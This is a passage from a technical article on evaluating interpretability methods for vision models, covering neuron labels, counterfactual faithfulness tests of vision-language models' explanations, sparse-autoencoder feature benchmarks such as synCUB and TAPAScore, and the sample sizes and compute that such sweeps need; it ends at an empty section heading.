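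Part of LINE's lead over CLIP-Dissect may also come from the vocabulary each method was given. On a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, CLIP-Dissect had an AUC of 0.95 in the *CoSy* study, where it could choose ImageNet class names. Zaigrajew and colleagues left those names out of its list, and it scored 0.87 on their sample of neurons. LINE, which starts from those names, scored 0.97.

They also tested some labels by removing the labelled object from photographs with an image editor. Activation fell almost to zero when a volcano or a steam train was removed. This is stronger evidence than a high score on drawings, because the rest of the scene stays much the same. However, the editor sometimes left the object in place or changed something else, and some edited images had a different resolution, which could lower activations by itself. Anyone who runs such a loop should reserve a second image model,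 a set of photographs and a set of near misses for the final test.

### A model's reasons for its own answer

The 2025 test by Ding and colleagues treats a vision-language model's explanation of its own answer as a prediction about what will happen if the image changes. It has five steps:

1. The model answers a question about a photograph and then gives the most important visual reason.
2. A language model picks out the feature that supposedly decided the answer and writes an instruction to alter it.
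3. An image editor carries out the instruction.
4. The model answers the same question about the edited image and explains itself again.
5. A language model acts as judge. It gives one point if the new answer fits the edit and another if the new explanation reflects it.

The final score is the product of the two points, so an example passes only if it earns both. In one example, a model dated a street scene to the 1950s because of the cars. After the editor replaced them with 1990s cars, the model answered "1990s" and cited a 1990s sports car. In another, a model recognised rugby by the oval ball. The editor was instructed to replace it with a round football, but the model still answered "rugby" and cited an oval ball.

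The researchers ran one edit for each image-question pair. The published averages also determine how often only one of the two points was earned.

| Model | Both fit the edit | Only the answer | Only the explanation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 44% | 16% | 7% | 33% |
| Pixtral 12B | 50% | 10% | 12% | 28% |
| InternVL3 14B | 56% | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 56% | 10% | 7% | 28% |
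| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% | 4% | 7% | 22% |

The clearest evidence of an unfaithful explanation is in the fourth column, where the model noticed the change but gave an answer that didn't fit it. The feature it had cited probably wasn't decisive. This happened in only 7% to 12% of cases. The "neither" cases are more common and harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the image or missed a small change, or the editor may have changed nothing. With 120 examples, each pass rate is uncertain by about 8 or 9 percentage points either way. All five models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

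As with the sun and the dog, a correct explanation can fail the test if other evidence remains in the image, such as goalposts that still indicate rugby. An incorrect explanation can also pass, because filling a street with 1990s cars adds strong new evidence that a model might respond to even if it had originally dated the scene by the clothes. A better test would also edit features the model did not cite, such as the clothes, and check that these edits have less effect.

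Some edits also change more than one feature. The prompt for writing edit instructions specifies a single change, but one of its examples both turns a male firefighter into a woman and replaces the hose with a cello.

### The judge

The judge's prompt contains only text (the two answers, the two explanations and the editing instruction), so the judge cannot tell whether the football in the edited image is round. If the edit failed, the model loses points for describing the image correctly. The pixel check in the 2026 *EDCT-Bench* addresses part of this problem by excluding failed edits.

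Ding and colleagues also scored Gemini 2.5 Flash with different judges. With one image editor, it scored 0.674 when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge and 0.555 when Qwen3-235B was. The lower score is about the same as the published scores of InternVL3 and Qwen 2.5 VL. With a second editor, the scores were 0.657 and 0.584. The choice of judge can therefore affect a score as much as the difference between the best model and the next two.

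The researchers conclude that the more powerful language model should always do this job. But the comparison doesn't show which judge was more accurate, because nobody checked either against human decisions. Each judge also chose the features and wrote the editing instructions, so the two marked different edits. A fairer comparison would give each judge the same images and answers, and have people mark a sample. It should also include models from other companies as judges, since Gemini 2.5 Pro might favour answers from a related model.

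For some questions, researchers don't need a judge. If a generator sets the colour of a ball and the question has three possible answers, a simple program can check whether the answer changed as it should.

### Reasons the model leaves out

Editing the features cited in an explanation cannot reveal features that influenced the answer but were left out. To find those, researchers have to add or vary a cue and check whether the explanation includes it. Suppose a model switches to an option in 30 out of 100 questions when a coloured border is added around that option in the picture, and its reasoning includes the border in 6 of those 30. The acknowledgement rate is then 20%. Some answers would have changed without the border, so researchers also need repeated runs without it.

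*When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) cites 2025 work which found that models' written reasoning rarely mentions biases introduced through the image and more often mentions explicit cues in the text. *Beyond What They Say* and *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (both autumn 2026) also study how well such reasoning reflects what drives the answer.

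A correct answer is weak evidence that a model's stated reasoning is faithful. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) found that correct answers corresponded only weakly with reasoning steps that match the image. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) tested models that reason with both text and visual information. Altering the visual steps, which looked like evidence for the answers, left those answers nearly unchanged, while altering the text changed them significantly.

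*When to Call an Apple Red* points out that when a question has a correct answer, a model may contradict its explanation simply because the question is hard, so a contradiction doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is wrong. The paper therefore compares models' behaviour with rules they state themselves, and concludes that people follow their own rules but vision-language models don't.

A stated rule is particularly easy to test with a sweep. Suppose a model's stated rule is to call an apple red when at least half of its surface is red. A program can draw apples from 0% to 100% red in steps of 10%, and the model's answer should switch at 50%. If the answer switches at 20%, or changes when only the background does, the stated rule is wrong. This test needs neither an image editor nor a judge.

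## Testing sparse-autoencoder features with pairs of images that differ in one attribute

Some explanations are qualitative claims that a model represents a property. If a feature supposedly represents "striped belly", a researcher can test this with two images of the same bird, one with a plain belly and one with a striped belly. The feature should be active only for the striped belly.

Such features are usually latents of a sparse autoencoder. A vision model such as CLIP or DINOv2 turns an image into an embedding x, a list of hundreds of numbers. The SAE then computes

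z = σ(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

where W_enc, W_dec and b are learned weights. The function σ sets most values to zero, so only a few latents in z are active. The second line rebuilds the embedding. Each latent has its own direction (a column of W_dec), and the SAE adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to their activations. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while limiting how many latents are active. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the K largest activations. With K = 32 and a dictionary of 1,024 latents, it describes every image with at most 32 of them.

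This training uses no labels for stripes or bellies, and a second run can produce different latents. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2 embeddings with different random seeds and paired up the most similar directions. The average cosine similarity was only about 0.5. They take this to mean, roughly, that half the concepts reappear in a rerun, but it could also mean that every concept changes somewhat.

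As with neurons, the photographs that most activate a latent are not enough to establish what it means. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent that best matched the label "sports ball". Its top four photographs all showed tennis scenes, but at least one had no visible ball. The latent may respond to tennis in general rather than to balls, and removing the ball from a tennis photograph would help test this.

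### Making the pairs

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) presents two edits of this kind. Changing a green traffic light to red strongly shifted a few latents, and the driving model stopped instead of going forward. Adding a stop sign shortened the model's planned path. The paper shows the five latents that changed most after each edit, but any edit would produce a top five. Choosing the latents before making the edit would be a stricter test.

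Klotz and colleagues test sparse-autoencoder features with thousands of image pairs that differ in one attribute. Their synCUB dataset starts from CUB, a collection of bird photographs with labels for 312 attributes, such as bill shape and belly pattern. They give the image editor Flux2 one photograph to edit and another that shows the desired attribute, and instruct it to change that attribute while preserving the bird's identity, pose and background.

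For synCOCO, the editor removes objects from the everyday scenes in the COCO dataset but never adds any, because many additions would look unrealistic. The researchers choose the kind of object with the fewest instances in each scene, and the editor removes every instance.

A classifier flagged pairs where its predictions did not fit the edit. For synCUB, it flagged 54% of 3,063 pairs. The researchers inspected these by hand and removed 130, leaving 2,933. For synCOCO, they kept 2,534 of 9,000 generated pairs, all of which they checked. The classifier was little help for synCOCO, because the researchers rejected 36% of the pairs it had passed and 37% of the flagged pairs they inspected, although the flagged pairs they inspected favoured rare objects.

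They also rechecked 300 synCUB pairs without knowing which ones the classifier had flagged. This time they rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs and 10.7% of the others. They conclude that about 10% of the unflagged pairs are faulty. But the original inspection had rejected only about 8% of the flagged pairs, so some faulty pairs probably remain among those too.

### Matching latents to attributes

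Before using the pairs, Klotz and colleagues need to know which latents should respond. They treat each latent as on or off and compare it with the attribute labels of the original photographs. The simplest method picks the latent with the highest F1 score for each attribute. However, SAEs often split a concept among several latents, so the researchers also build groups with a greedy procedure:

1. Start with all the photographs that show the attribute.
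2. Choose the latent that best matches the photographs still unexplained.
3. Add it to the group, which counts as on if any of its latents is on.
4. Cross off the photographs this latent explains and repeat, stopping when another latent would not raise the group's F1 or the group has three latents.

Step 2 uses a version of F1 with an adjustable balance:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

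The recommended setting, β = 0.5, favours precision. Later latents can add photographs that the first one missed, but they cannot remove the ones it wrongly included. Suppose there are ten photographs, and photographs 1 to 4 show a striped belly.

| Latent | Photographs where it is on | F1 | F_0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C | 3, 4, 6 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

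The best single latent is B, with an F1 of 0.75. The greedy procedure starts with A, which leaves photographs 3 and 4 uncovered, and then adds C. The group of A and C is on for photographs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so its F1 is 0.89. With β = 1, the procedure would start with B, add C and reach an F1 of only 0.80.

Klotz and colleagues motivate the groups with the example of a striped belly, which an SAE splits into one latent for stripes and one for bellies. Their procedure would handle this example badly. In their algorithm and text, a group is on when at least one of its latents is on, so this group would also be on for striped wings and plain bellies. (One published formula instead requires all the latents to be on.) The groups are better suited to a concept that an SAE splits into cases, such as striped bellies on small birds and striped bellies on large birds.

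The matching score is the average F1 over all attributes. A larger dictionary is more likely to produce matches by chance, so the researchers subtract the score of an untrained SAE with random weights. This null baseline rises steadily with dictionary size.

### Scoring a pair

The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) asks whether the matched groups switch in the right direction. Let on(G, image) be 1 if any latent in group G is on and 0 otherwise. For an edit that adds one attribute and removes another,

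δ_add = on(G_add, edited) − on(G_add, original)

δ_rem = on(G_rem, edited) − on(G_rem, original)

TAPAScore = average δ_add − average δ_rem

A perfect score is 2 on synCUB and 1 on synCOCO, which has only removals. Here is an invented pair in which a solid belly becomes striped.

| Latent | Matched attribute | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | striped belly | off | off |
| C | striped belly | off | on |
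| D | solid belly | on | off |
| E | solid belly | on | on |

The striped group switches on, so δ_add = 1 − 0 = 1. The solid group stays on because of latent E, so δ_rem = 1 − 1 = 0. The pair contributes 1 − 0 = 1 to the average. If E had also switched off, δ_rem would be −1 and the pair would contribute 2. D's correct response does not raise the score, because one unresponsive latent is enough to keep the group on.

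The score also ignores activation strength, so a fall from 9 to 0.1 counts as no change. Klotz and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they consider a latent poorly separated if different strengths mean different things. Their on-off matching method had higher TAPAScores than one that uses activation strength, but the comparison favours their method because TAPAScore is also on-off.

To check for side effects, they measured how often a group switched when its matched attribute had not been edited. This happened in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. They call these rates low, but 21% seems high for edits that should change only one attribute. Random switching in both directions would largely cancel out in TAPAScore, so it probably does not inflate the score. However, these rates suggest that many groups are not very selective, or that the edits changed more than they should.

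### Can the scores recognise an untrained SAE?

Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. Their matching score dropped clearly in both cases, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. Three existing metrics did worse:

- CKNNA, which measures whether images keep the same neighbours after encoding, was higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones.
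- The MonoSemanticity score, which measures how similar a latent's activating images are, hardly changed on either dataset.
- The Feature Monosemanticity Score, which trains a predictor to relate latents to attributes, hardly changed on CUB but did better on COCO.

The last two are meant for individual latents, and the researchers averaged them over a whole SAE, so the comparison is a little unfair.

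An untrained SAE is also an easy baseline to beat. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used harder baselines for language models. In two of them, either the encoder or the decoder was fixed at random values and the rest was trained. In a third, the decoder's directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. These baselines did about as well as fully trained SAEs on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

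However, the decoder with limited movement is not a true null baseline. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but they can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any useful direction. An SAE with a completely fixed random encoder or decoder would be a good next test for TAPAScore.

### Larger dictionaries

Klotz and colleagues trained four types of SAE with 128 to 4,096 latents. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a batch of images rather than for each image, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka learns smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. The table summarises the results for CLIP embeddings, with the untrained baseline subtracted from the matching scores.

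| SAE type | Matching on CUB | TAPAScore on synCUB | TAPAScore on synCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | best at 512 | follows matching | falls in the largest dictionaries |
| Matryoshka | best at 256 | follows matching | best at 2,048, but low overall |
| TopK | best at 2,048 | peaks early, then drops sharply | falls in the largest dictionaries |
| JumpReLU | best at 4,096 | roughly stable | falls only at 4,096 |

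On COCO, matching improved for every type up to about 512 to 1,024 latents and then levelled off or rose slowly. Groups of latents matched better than single latents throughout. On CUB, all four types performed well below supervised classifiers trained on the same embeddings, so the embeddings contain attribute information that the latents do not isolate.

The researchers recommend moderately sized dictionaries, but the evidence for this is mixed. With DINOv2 embeddings, the drops in TAPAScore were milder, and Matryoshka kept improving up to the largest sizes on synCUB. CUB also provides fewer than 12,000 embeddings, one per photograph. A dictionary of 4,096 latents can easily overfit so little data, and the reconstruction error of BatchTopK and Matryoshka on CUB rose with dictionary size. A large dictionary trained on millions of images might not have this problem.

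Matching and TAPAScore correlated positively on synCUB across SAE types and sizes. On synCOCO, the correlation was near zero for groups and negative for single latents. The paper's conclusion that the two largely agree therefore holds for synCUB but not for synCOCO, and a good match on photographs does not reliably predict a correct response to an edit.

### Collages and unusual birds

Fel and colleagues test SAEs on simpler images, collages of four objects such as gems. They made twelve datasets of 2,000 collages, each drawing on between 9 and 20 kinds of object, and gave the SAE exactly one latent per kind. For object j, the score is the best accuracy that any latent i can achieve with any threshold λ:

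accuracy_j = max over i and λ of P((z_i > λ) = y_j)

Here y_j indicates whether the object is present. Standard SAEs averaged 0.80 to 0.83. Archetypal SAEs, whose directions must be weighted averages of real embeddings, reached 0.95 to 0.96.

The gap looks larger when compared with a null baseline, a latent that is always off and is therefore correct whenever the object is absent. If each collage shows four different kinds of object and all kinds are equally common, this baseline's accuracy is 1 − 4/9 = 0.56 with nine kinds and 1 − 4/20 = 0.80 with twenty. The standard SAEs may therefore have learned much less than an accuracy of 0.80 suggests.

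Archetypal SAEs were also more consistent between runs, with a similarity of 0.93 on DINOv2, compared with 0.54 for TopK. But consistency does not guarantee correct concepts. Convex NMF, an older method, was just as consistent but scored only 0.76 on the collages. The benchmark also gives the SAE the number of concepts to find, which nobody knows for ordinary photographs.

Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, generated more realistic images, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Because an image model prompted for such a bird tends to draw an ordinary blue jay, they generated two images together from the same noise, one of the blue jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. In the early denoising steps, they averaged the two noise predictions where these were similar, and afterward they generated the images separately. They kept the 10% of images to which another model assigned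 the highest confidence for the new attribute, and people checked a sample. The final set has 38,400 images, 50 for each of 768 combinations of species and attribute.

SUB tests concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of attributes and then use it to name the species. The original version was about 96% accurate on CUB's attributes but detected the new attribute in only 41% of SUB images. The best model detected it in 45.7%, compared with 94.0% for people. That model also correctly rejected the replaced attribute 87.2% of the time, so the average of its two rates is 66%. Bader and colleagues describe the detection rate as worse than chance, but 50% is a poor baseline for detection alone, because a cautious model marks few attributes as present. The detection rate is still poor, which suggests that the models infer attributes from the species.

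A latent that responds to blue jays could have the same problem, because it may match the label "blue crown" well on ordinary photographs. Tests on SUB could give reason to suspect this, but SUB has no image of the same bird before the change. The synCUB pairs include that image, so they can show whether changing the crown switches the latent on or off.

### Generating activations instead of images

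Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, skip images and generate the activations that an SAE receives:

a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

Each of 16,384 features has a known direction dᵢ in a 768-dimensional space and a strength cᵢ, which is zero when the feature is off. The correct answer is therefore known exactly, with no faulty edits or missing labels. Some features tend to occur together, and some can be on only when a more general feature is also on. For example, "golden retriever" requires "dog".

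The best SAEs reached an average F1 of about 0.88 at detecting the benchmark's features, compared with 0.974 for supervised classifiers. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. The SAEs fell short even though every feature was a linear direction, as SAEs assume. The benchmark cannot show whether a vision model represents stripes as a linear direction, or whether any latent responds to them.

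*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used this setting to check popular scores for language-model SAEs. It compared the scores of 35 trained SAEs with how closely their directions matched the true ones. Sparse probing, which tries to identify a concept from a few latents, was the most reliable score, with rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 when it used 16 latents.

Two scores based on deleting latents performed poorly. Targeted Probe Perturbation checks whether deleting the latents for one concept harms a classifier for that concept more than classifiers for related concepts. At its standard setting, its correlation with the ground truth was −0.03. Spurious Correlation Removal checks whether deleting latents removes a classifier's bias. It gave a perfect SAE, built from the true features, a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On a real language model, both scores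 fell during training when calculated by deleting 500 latents.

TAPAScore changes the input and measures how the latents change, so these failures do not directly apply to it. Researchers could still test it the same way, by using a program to generate pairs of activations that differ in one known feature and checking whether TAPAScore ranks a perfect SAE first.

### What current vision SAEs achieve

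In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared 27 combinations of SAE type, vision model and dataset. The SAEs reproduced 89% to 99% of the variance in the embeddings. To measure interpretability, they had a language model read captions of image patches, guess what a latent responds to, and predict its activations on other images. The average correlation between predicted and real activations was only 0.02 to 0.43, depending on the combination.

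These values may be low partly because the captions can leave out whatever the latent responds to. One of the three SAE types was also hardly sparse, with about half its latents active at once. In a user study, the language model's scores correlated with people's at 0.62, but this correlation is based on 14 images and two latents, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. Most of the standard SAE metrics correlated weakly with one another and with the new score. Chiaburu and colleagues therefore support more testing against known answers and cite the work on synCUB and synCOCO as an example.

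### Properties without a label

One objection to these tests is that a latent may track a real property that nobody has labelled. Fel and colleagues found DINOv2 latents that seemed to respond to the shadows of dogs, to the edges of petals, and to barbers but not their clients. COCO has no labels for these. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that unmatched latents may capture background or low-level properties that matter to the model.

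Labels can also categorize attributes differently from the model. One group of latents matched to "orange upperparts" was most active for birds with orange plumage, but in three of the four photographs that activated it most, the orange was on the underparts. "Orange" may describe these latents very well, but they score poorly because CUB's labels specify the body part.

The objection is a good reason to read the matching score as a measure of how well an SAE covers a particular list of human concepts, not as the share of its latents that mean something. The score averages over attributes, so an SAE with one perfect latent for each attribute and thousands of meaningless ones would still get the maximum score. An SAE full of meaningful latents would score badly if none of them matched an attribute on the list.

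The objection applies less to testing a specific claim, because researchers can make pairs for a property that no dataset labels. For the dog-shadow latent, they could render a dog with and without its shadow, then do the same for a chair. The latent should respond to the first change and not the second. Somebody still has to think of dog shadows first, and *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) describes establishing the precise visual meaning of such features as a continuing challenge.

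## How many images, trained models and hours a sweep needs

Testing one claim about dog shadows takes a handful of images, but a sweep that compares explanation methods can take more than a hundred million model runs. The number is a product:

model runs = images × runs per explanation × methods × networks × training repeats

A training repeat means training the same kind of network again from a different random start, known as a seed. The researcher also has to make the images and train the networks:

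total time = model runs × time per run + images × time to make one + networks × training repeats × time to train one

Some sweeps also change the training data at every level, as in the signal-strength curves for PatternLocal, so the training time is multiplied by the number of levels too.

The runs per explanation vary most. These are the settings Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used for their silhouettes:

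| Method | What it runs | Model runs per heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | the image itself | 1 |
| KernelSHAP | versions with regions switched off | 25 |
| Integrated Gradients | steps between a black image and the real one | 50 |
| RISE | randomly masked versions | 600 |
| LIME | versions with regions switched off | 1,500 |

The two gradient methods also need a backward pass on each run, which makes the run take two or three times as long. Since the number of runs differs so much between methods, it is better to add up their runs than to multiply by the number of methods. These five need 2,176 runs per image, and RISE and LIME account for 97% of them. The settings can also affect the scores. LIME had 60 times as many runs as KernelSHAP, which may partly explain LIME's higher AUC.

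### A bill for six factors

Suppose a researcher tests RISE on six factors with five levels each. The full factorial design has 5⁶ = 15,625 images, so at 600 masks per image, RISE needs about 9.4 million model runs for one network. Testing three architectures, each trained five times, brings the total to 15 networks and about 141 million runs. Orthogonal designs need far fewer runs because they use only a balanced fraction of the combinations.

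| Images | Runs, one network | Runs, 15 networks | GPU time, one network | GPU time, 15 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,625 (all combinations) | 9.4 million | 141 million | 13 days | 195 days |
| 625 | 375,000 | 5.6 million | 12.5 hours | 8 days |
| 125 | 75,000 | 1.1 million | 2.5 hours | 38 hours |

The times are rough because they are based on an estimate by Hesse and colleagues that evaluating RISE on 2,500 FunnyBirds images takes about 50 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). That is 72 seconds per image, which covers the whole evaluation rather than a single heatmap. Using a different number of masks or a newer chip would change this rate.

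With a well-chosen set of 125 images, a researcher can still estimate main effects free of two-factor interactions, but can't tell those interactions apart. Six factors form 15 pairs, and each pair's interaction takes 4 × 4 = 16 numbers to describe, for a total of 240, which is more than 125 images can supply. The researcher might see that some pair of factors interacts without learning which, and a shortcut can be this kind of interaction. A good 625-image design can separate all 15 two-factor interactions if interactions among three or more factors are negligible, and it looks like the best of the three designs for most purposes.

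### Making images and training networks

Generating the images usually takes little time compared with running RISE on them. *FunnyBirds* gives no rendering time, but *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) measured how long two kinds of generative model took to generate altered medical images. Once the models were trained, each image took at most about 2.5 seconds on one GPU. At that rate, 15,625 images would take about 11 hours and 625 would take about 26 minutes.

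Small networks can also be quick to train. Gjølbye and colleagues needed 10 to 15 minutes on one processor core to train a classifier on the tetromino images. Tuning the explanation methods took the most computation. For each combination of rule and signal strength, they tried 200 settings on 500 to 2,000 validation images. Each tuning run took 12 to 24 hours on 12 cores, roughly 600 to 1,700 times as much processor time as training the classifier.

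Some tests delete the features an explanation ranks highest and then retrain the model, so that it is familiar with the damaged inputs. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) did this on tabular data with 5 deletion levels, 5 methods, 2 datasets and 4 seeds, for a total of 200 trainings. These took about 7 hours on one A100, or about two minutes each. The same test on a large image classifier would need 200 much longer trainings.

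Training a second network to produce the heatmaps can reduce computing time. For one transformer, the explainer in *Learn to Rank* took about 4.5 hours to train on four GPUs. It saved time overall after roughly 1,000, 14,000 or 19,000 heatmaps, depending on which slower method it replaced. A full six-factor sweep would pass the first two thresholds, but a 125-image sweep wouldn't reach any of them. Each new target network also needs its own explainer, and testing whether RISE is faithful still requires running RISE.

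### How many images separate two methods

To tell two methods apart, a researcher needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s_d² / δ²

images, where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and s_d is the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores on the same image. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size δ. If both scores have standard deviation s and correlation r across images, then s_d² = 2s²(1 − r).

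In the silhouette test, the similarity scores of the gradient methods had a standard deviation of about 0.43. This gives the following numbers of images:

| Difference to detect | Separate images for each method | Same images, r = 0.5 | Same images, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 290 each | 145 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 1,160 each | 580 | 116 |
| 0.02 | 7,260 each | 3,630 | 726 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many images, but testing both methods on the same images can remove the need for most of them. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients scored 0.378 and 0.380 on the silhouettes. Even if the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.99 across images, confirming that gap would take about 7,300 images. The validation set had 470, so there is no point in ranking these two methods.

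*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a common shortcut for calculating sample size that counts the variance of only one of the two systems and so halves the result. Separating accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3 takes 1,028 test items, but the shortcut gives about 514.

Some scores, such as the preservation check in FunnyBirds, are yes or no for each image. With these scores, images on which two methods get the same result provide no evidence about which method is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) derives the smallest detectable difference for such scores as about 2.8 × √(d / n), where n is the number of items and d is the share of them on which the methods' results differ. With 500 images, this is 4 percentage points if the methods differ on 10% of them and 8 points if they differ on 40%.

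With a standard deviation of 0.43 and unrelated images at each level, the full six-factor sweep can detect differences as small as 0.03 between two levels of a factor. The 625-image design can detect differences of 0.15. The 125-image design can detect only differences of 0.34 or more, so it would miss most gradual declines.

Hesse and colleagues checked whether 500 test images were enough by repeating six of their evaluations on 2,500. The mean of completeness, correctness and contrastivity changed by at most 0.009, so they kept 500. Single checks were less stable, and one changed by 0.106. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that change, because the rate was 0.59, which has a standard error of only 0.022 on 500 images. The benchmark can set its threshold for an "important" part automatically, so the threshold may have differed for the larger set. Five hundred images seem sufficient for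 the overall mean but not for comparing methods on a single check.

### One network, thousands of images

Testing a trained network on more images makes its result more precise, but doesn't show how much the result would change if the network were trained again. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, uses the term pseudoreplication for treating many measurements of one run as if they were separate runs. For example, a single simulation run with a million data packets is one experimental unit observed a million times. To avoid this mistake, researchers can reduce each run to one number and calculate the uncertainty from the spread of those numbers. Krishnamachari recommends runs with at least 10 different random seeds and considers 30 comfortable.

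Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.43 between images, and a method's average score has a standard deviation of 0.03 between training runs. Testing one network on 15,625 images gives an average with a standard error of 0.030, almost all of it from variation between training runs. Testing five networks on the same 500 images gives a standard error of 0.023 and takes about a sixth as many heatmaps. Beyond a few hundred images, adding another network can reduce the standard error more than adding thousands of images.

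Scores can differ as much between training runs as between methods. When Hesse and colleagues trained networks a second time, the mean score changed by up to 0.023 for the convolutional networks and 0.039 for the transformer, and scores on individual checks changed by up to 0.126. For the main results they trained each model twice and kept the more accurate run, so each published score comes from a single training run. On VGG16, Grad-CAM has a mean score of 0.86 and Integrated Gradients 0.85, and retraining could easily reverse that order.

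Chanin found a starker case with SAEs for language models. Chanin trained four versions that differed in a single setting, each from three seeds. On nine of the 34 benchmark scores, a different version came out best for each seed. Only 7 of the 34 scores showed differences between the versions that could confidently be distinguished from chance.

Retraining doesn't always change a ranking. *CASE* (2025) retrained DenseNet-201 with five seeds and got the same ranking of heatmap methods by how much their maps depend on the class. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that individual heatmaps can vary between seeds, but its summary correlations were mostly stable. Rankings may be steadier than raw scores because the quirks of a given network affect all the methods tested on it.

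Three seeds are a common compromise, but they give only a rough idea of the spread. A 95% confidence interval for the average extends 2.5 standard deviations either way with three seeds, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, trained 11 networks three times on each of three datasets, for a total of 99 training runs. Applying five heatmap methods then gave 495 sets of heatmaps. In most comparisons, larger networks did not have better-located heatmaps, but a modest effect of network size could go unnoticed with only three seeds.

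*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) also used three seeds for four kinds of network, and replaced one seed that gave a degenerate start. Replacing it was reasonable, since nobody would use a network that failed to train, but researchers should decide beforehand what counts as a failure.

RISE and LIME can add their own noise because they choose masked versions of each image at random. Averaging several heatmaps per image reduces this noise. In a language-model example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowered the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. Making ten heatmaps per image would also take ten times as much computation as making one.

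### Many tests and late choices

A six-factor sweep has 6 main effects and 15 two-factor interactions. If none of these effects is real, 21 independent tests at the 5% level have a 66% chance of at least one false positive. Sarkar used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 21 tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/21, the next below 0.05/20, and so on until one fails. That p-value and all larger ones count as not significant.

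*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) applied the same correction to comparisons between heatmap methods. Grad-CAM and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients did not differ significantly (p = 0.156), so their order in the ranking means little. XRAI, another heatmap method, beat LIME (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁷), but the effect size was only 0.039. If all the heatmaps in a comparison come from one trained network, the result applies only to that network, however small the p-value.

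No correction can help if the researcher chooses the score after seeing the results. In the silhouette test, a late choice could have made LIME the best method or the worst. Krishnamachari advises choosing the conditions and one primary score in advance and reporting every condition, including those where the favoured method loses. In a sweep, the levels count as conditions, because leaving out the smallest objects can hide the size at which a method starts to fail. Researchers can still explore if they test whatever they find on a fresh set of images. Sarkar kept separate images for the audit and the final test, and a generator makes separate sets easy to produce.

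### People's time

None of these sums include human work. Somebody has to decide which factors matter, and that is hard to speed up. The curve researchers spent months on ten neurons even though they had a program to draw the images. Rendering also takes a lot of initial work. Hesse and colleagues modelled 26 bird parts by hand, but could then render as many birds as they liked without checking each one.

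Edited photographs take less work to build but more to check. For synCOCO, the photographs with one kind of object removed, Klotz and colleagues divided the checking among four of themselves. They reviewed 3,992 pairs to get 2,534 usable ones, about 1.6 checks per usable pair. At that rate, a sweep of 15,625 edited images would take about 24,600 checks. At ten seconds each, the checks would take 68 hours, compared with less than three hours for the 625-image design.

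Checking can also eliminate every image of one kind. Klotz and colleagues rejected every pair in which the editor was supposed to remove a computer mouse, so synCOCO covers 79 of COCO's 80 categories. In a factorial sweep, such a failure would leave a whole level without images, and the researcher would have to drop that level or make its images another way.

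## Whether results carry over to photographs and to human users

People mostly use explanation methods on photographs, so a sweep is useful to them only if its results carry over. *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2024) gives the usual objection that synthetic datasets are much simpler than photographs, so results on them guarantee little about realistic settings. A network that only has to tell squares from circles may need little more than a few edge detectors, while one that recognises a thousand kinds of object combines far more features. A heatmap method that describes the first network well could therefore misdescribe the second.

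Hesse and colleagues accept that their rendered birds do not fully represent natural images. They argue that the test is valuable as long as methods do poorly even on these images, and they recommend using it alongside tests on photographs. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues go further and predict that a method that does poorly on their generated images would probably also do poorly on photographs whose features overlap in the same way.

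### Failures that may not carry over

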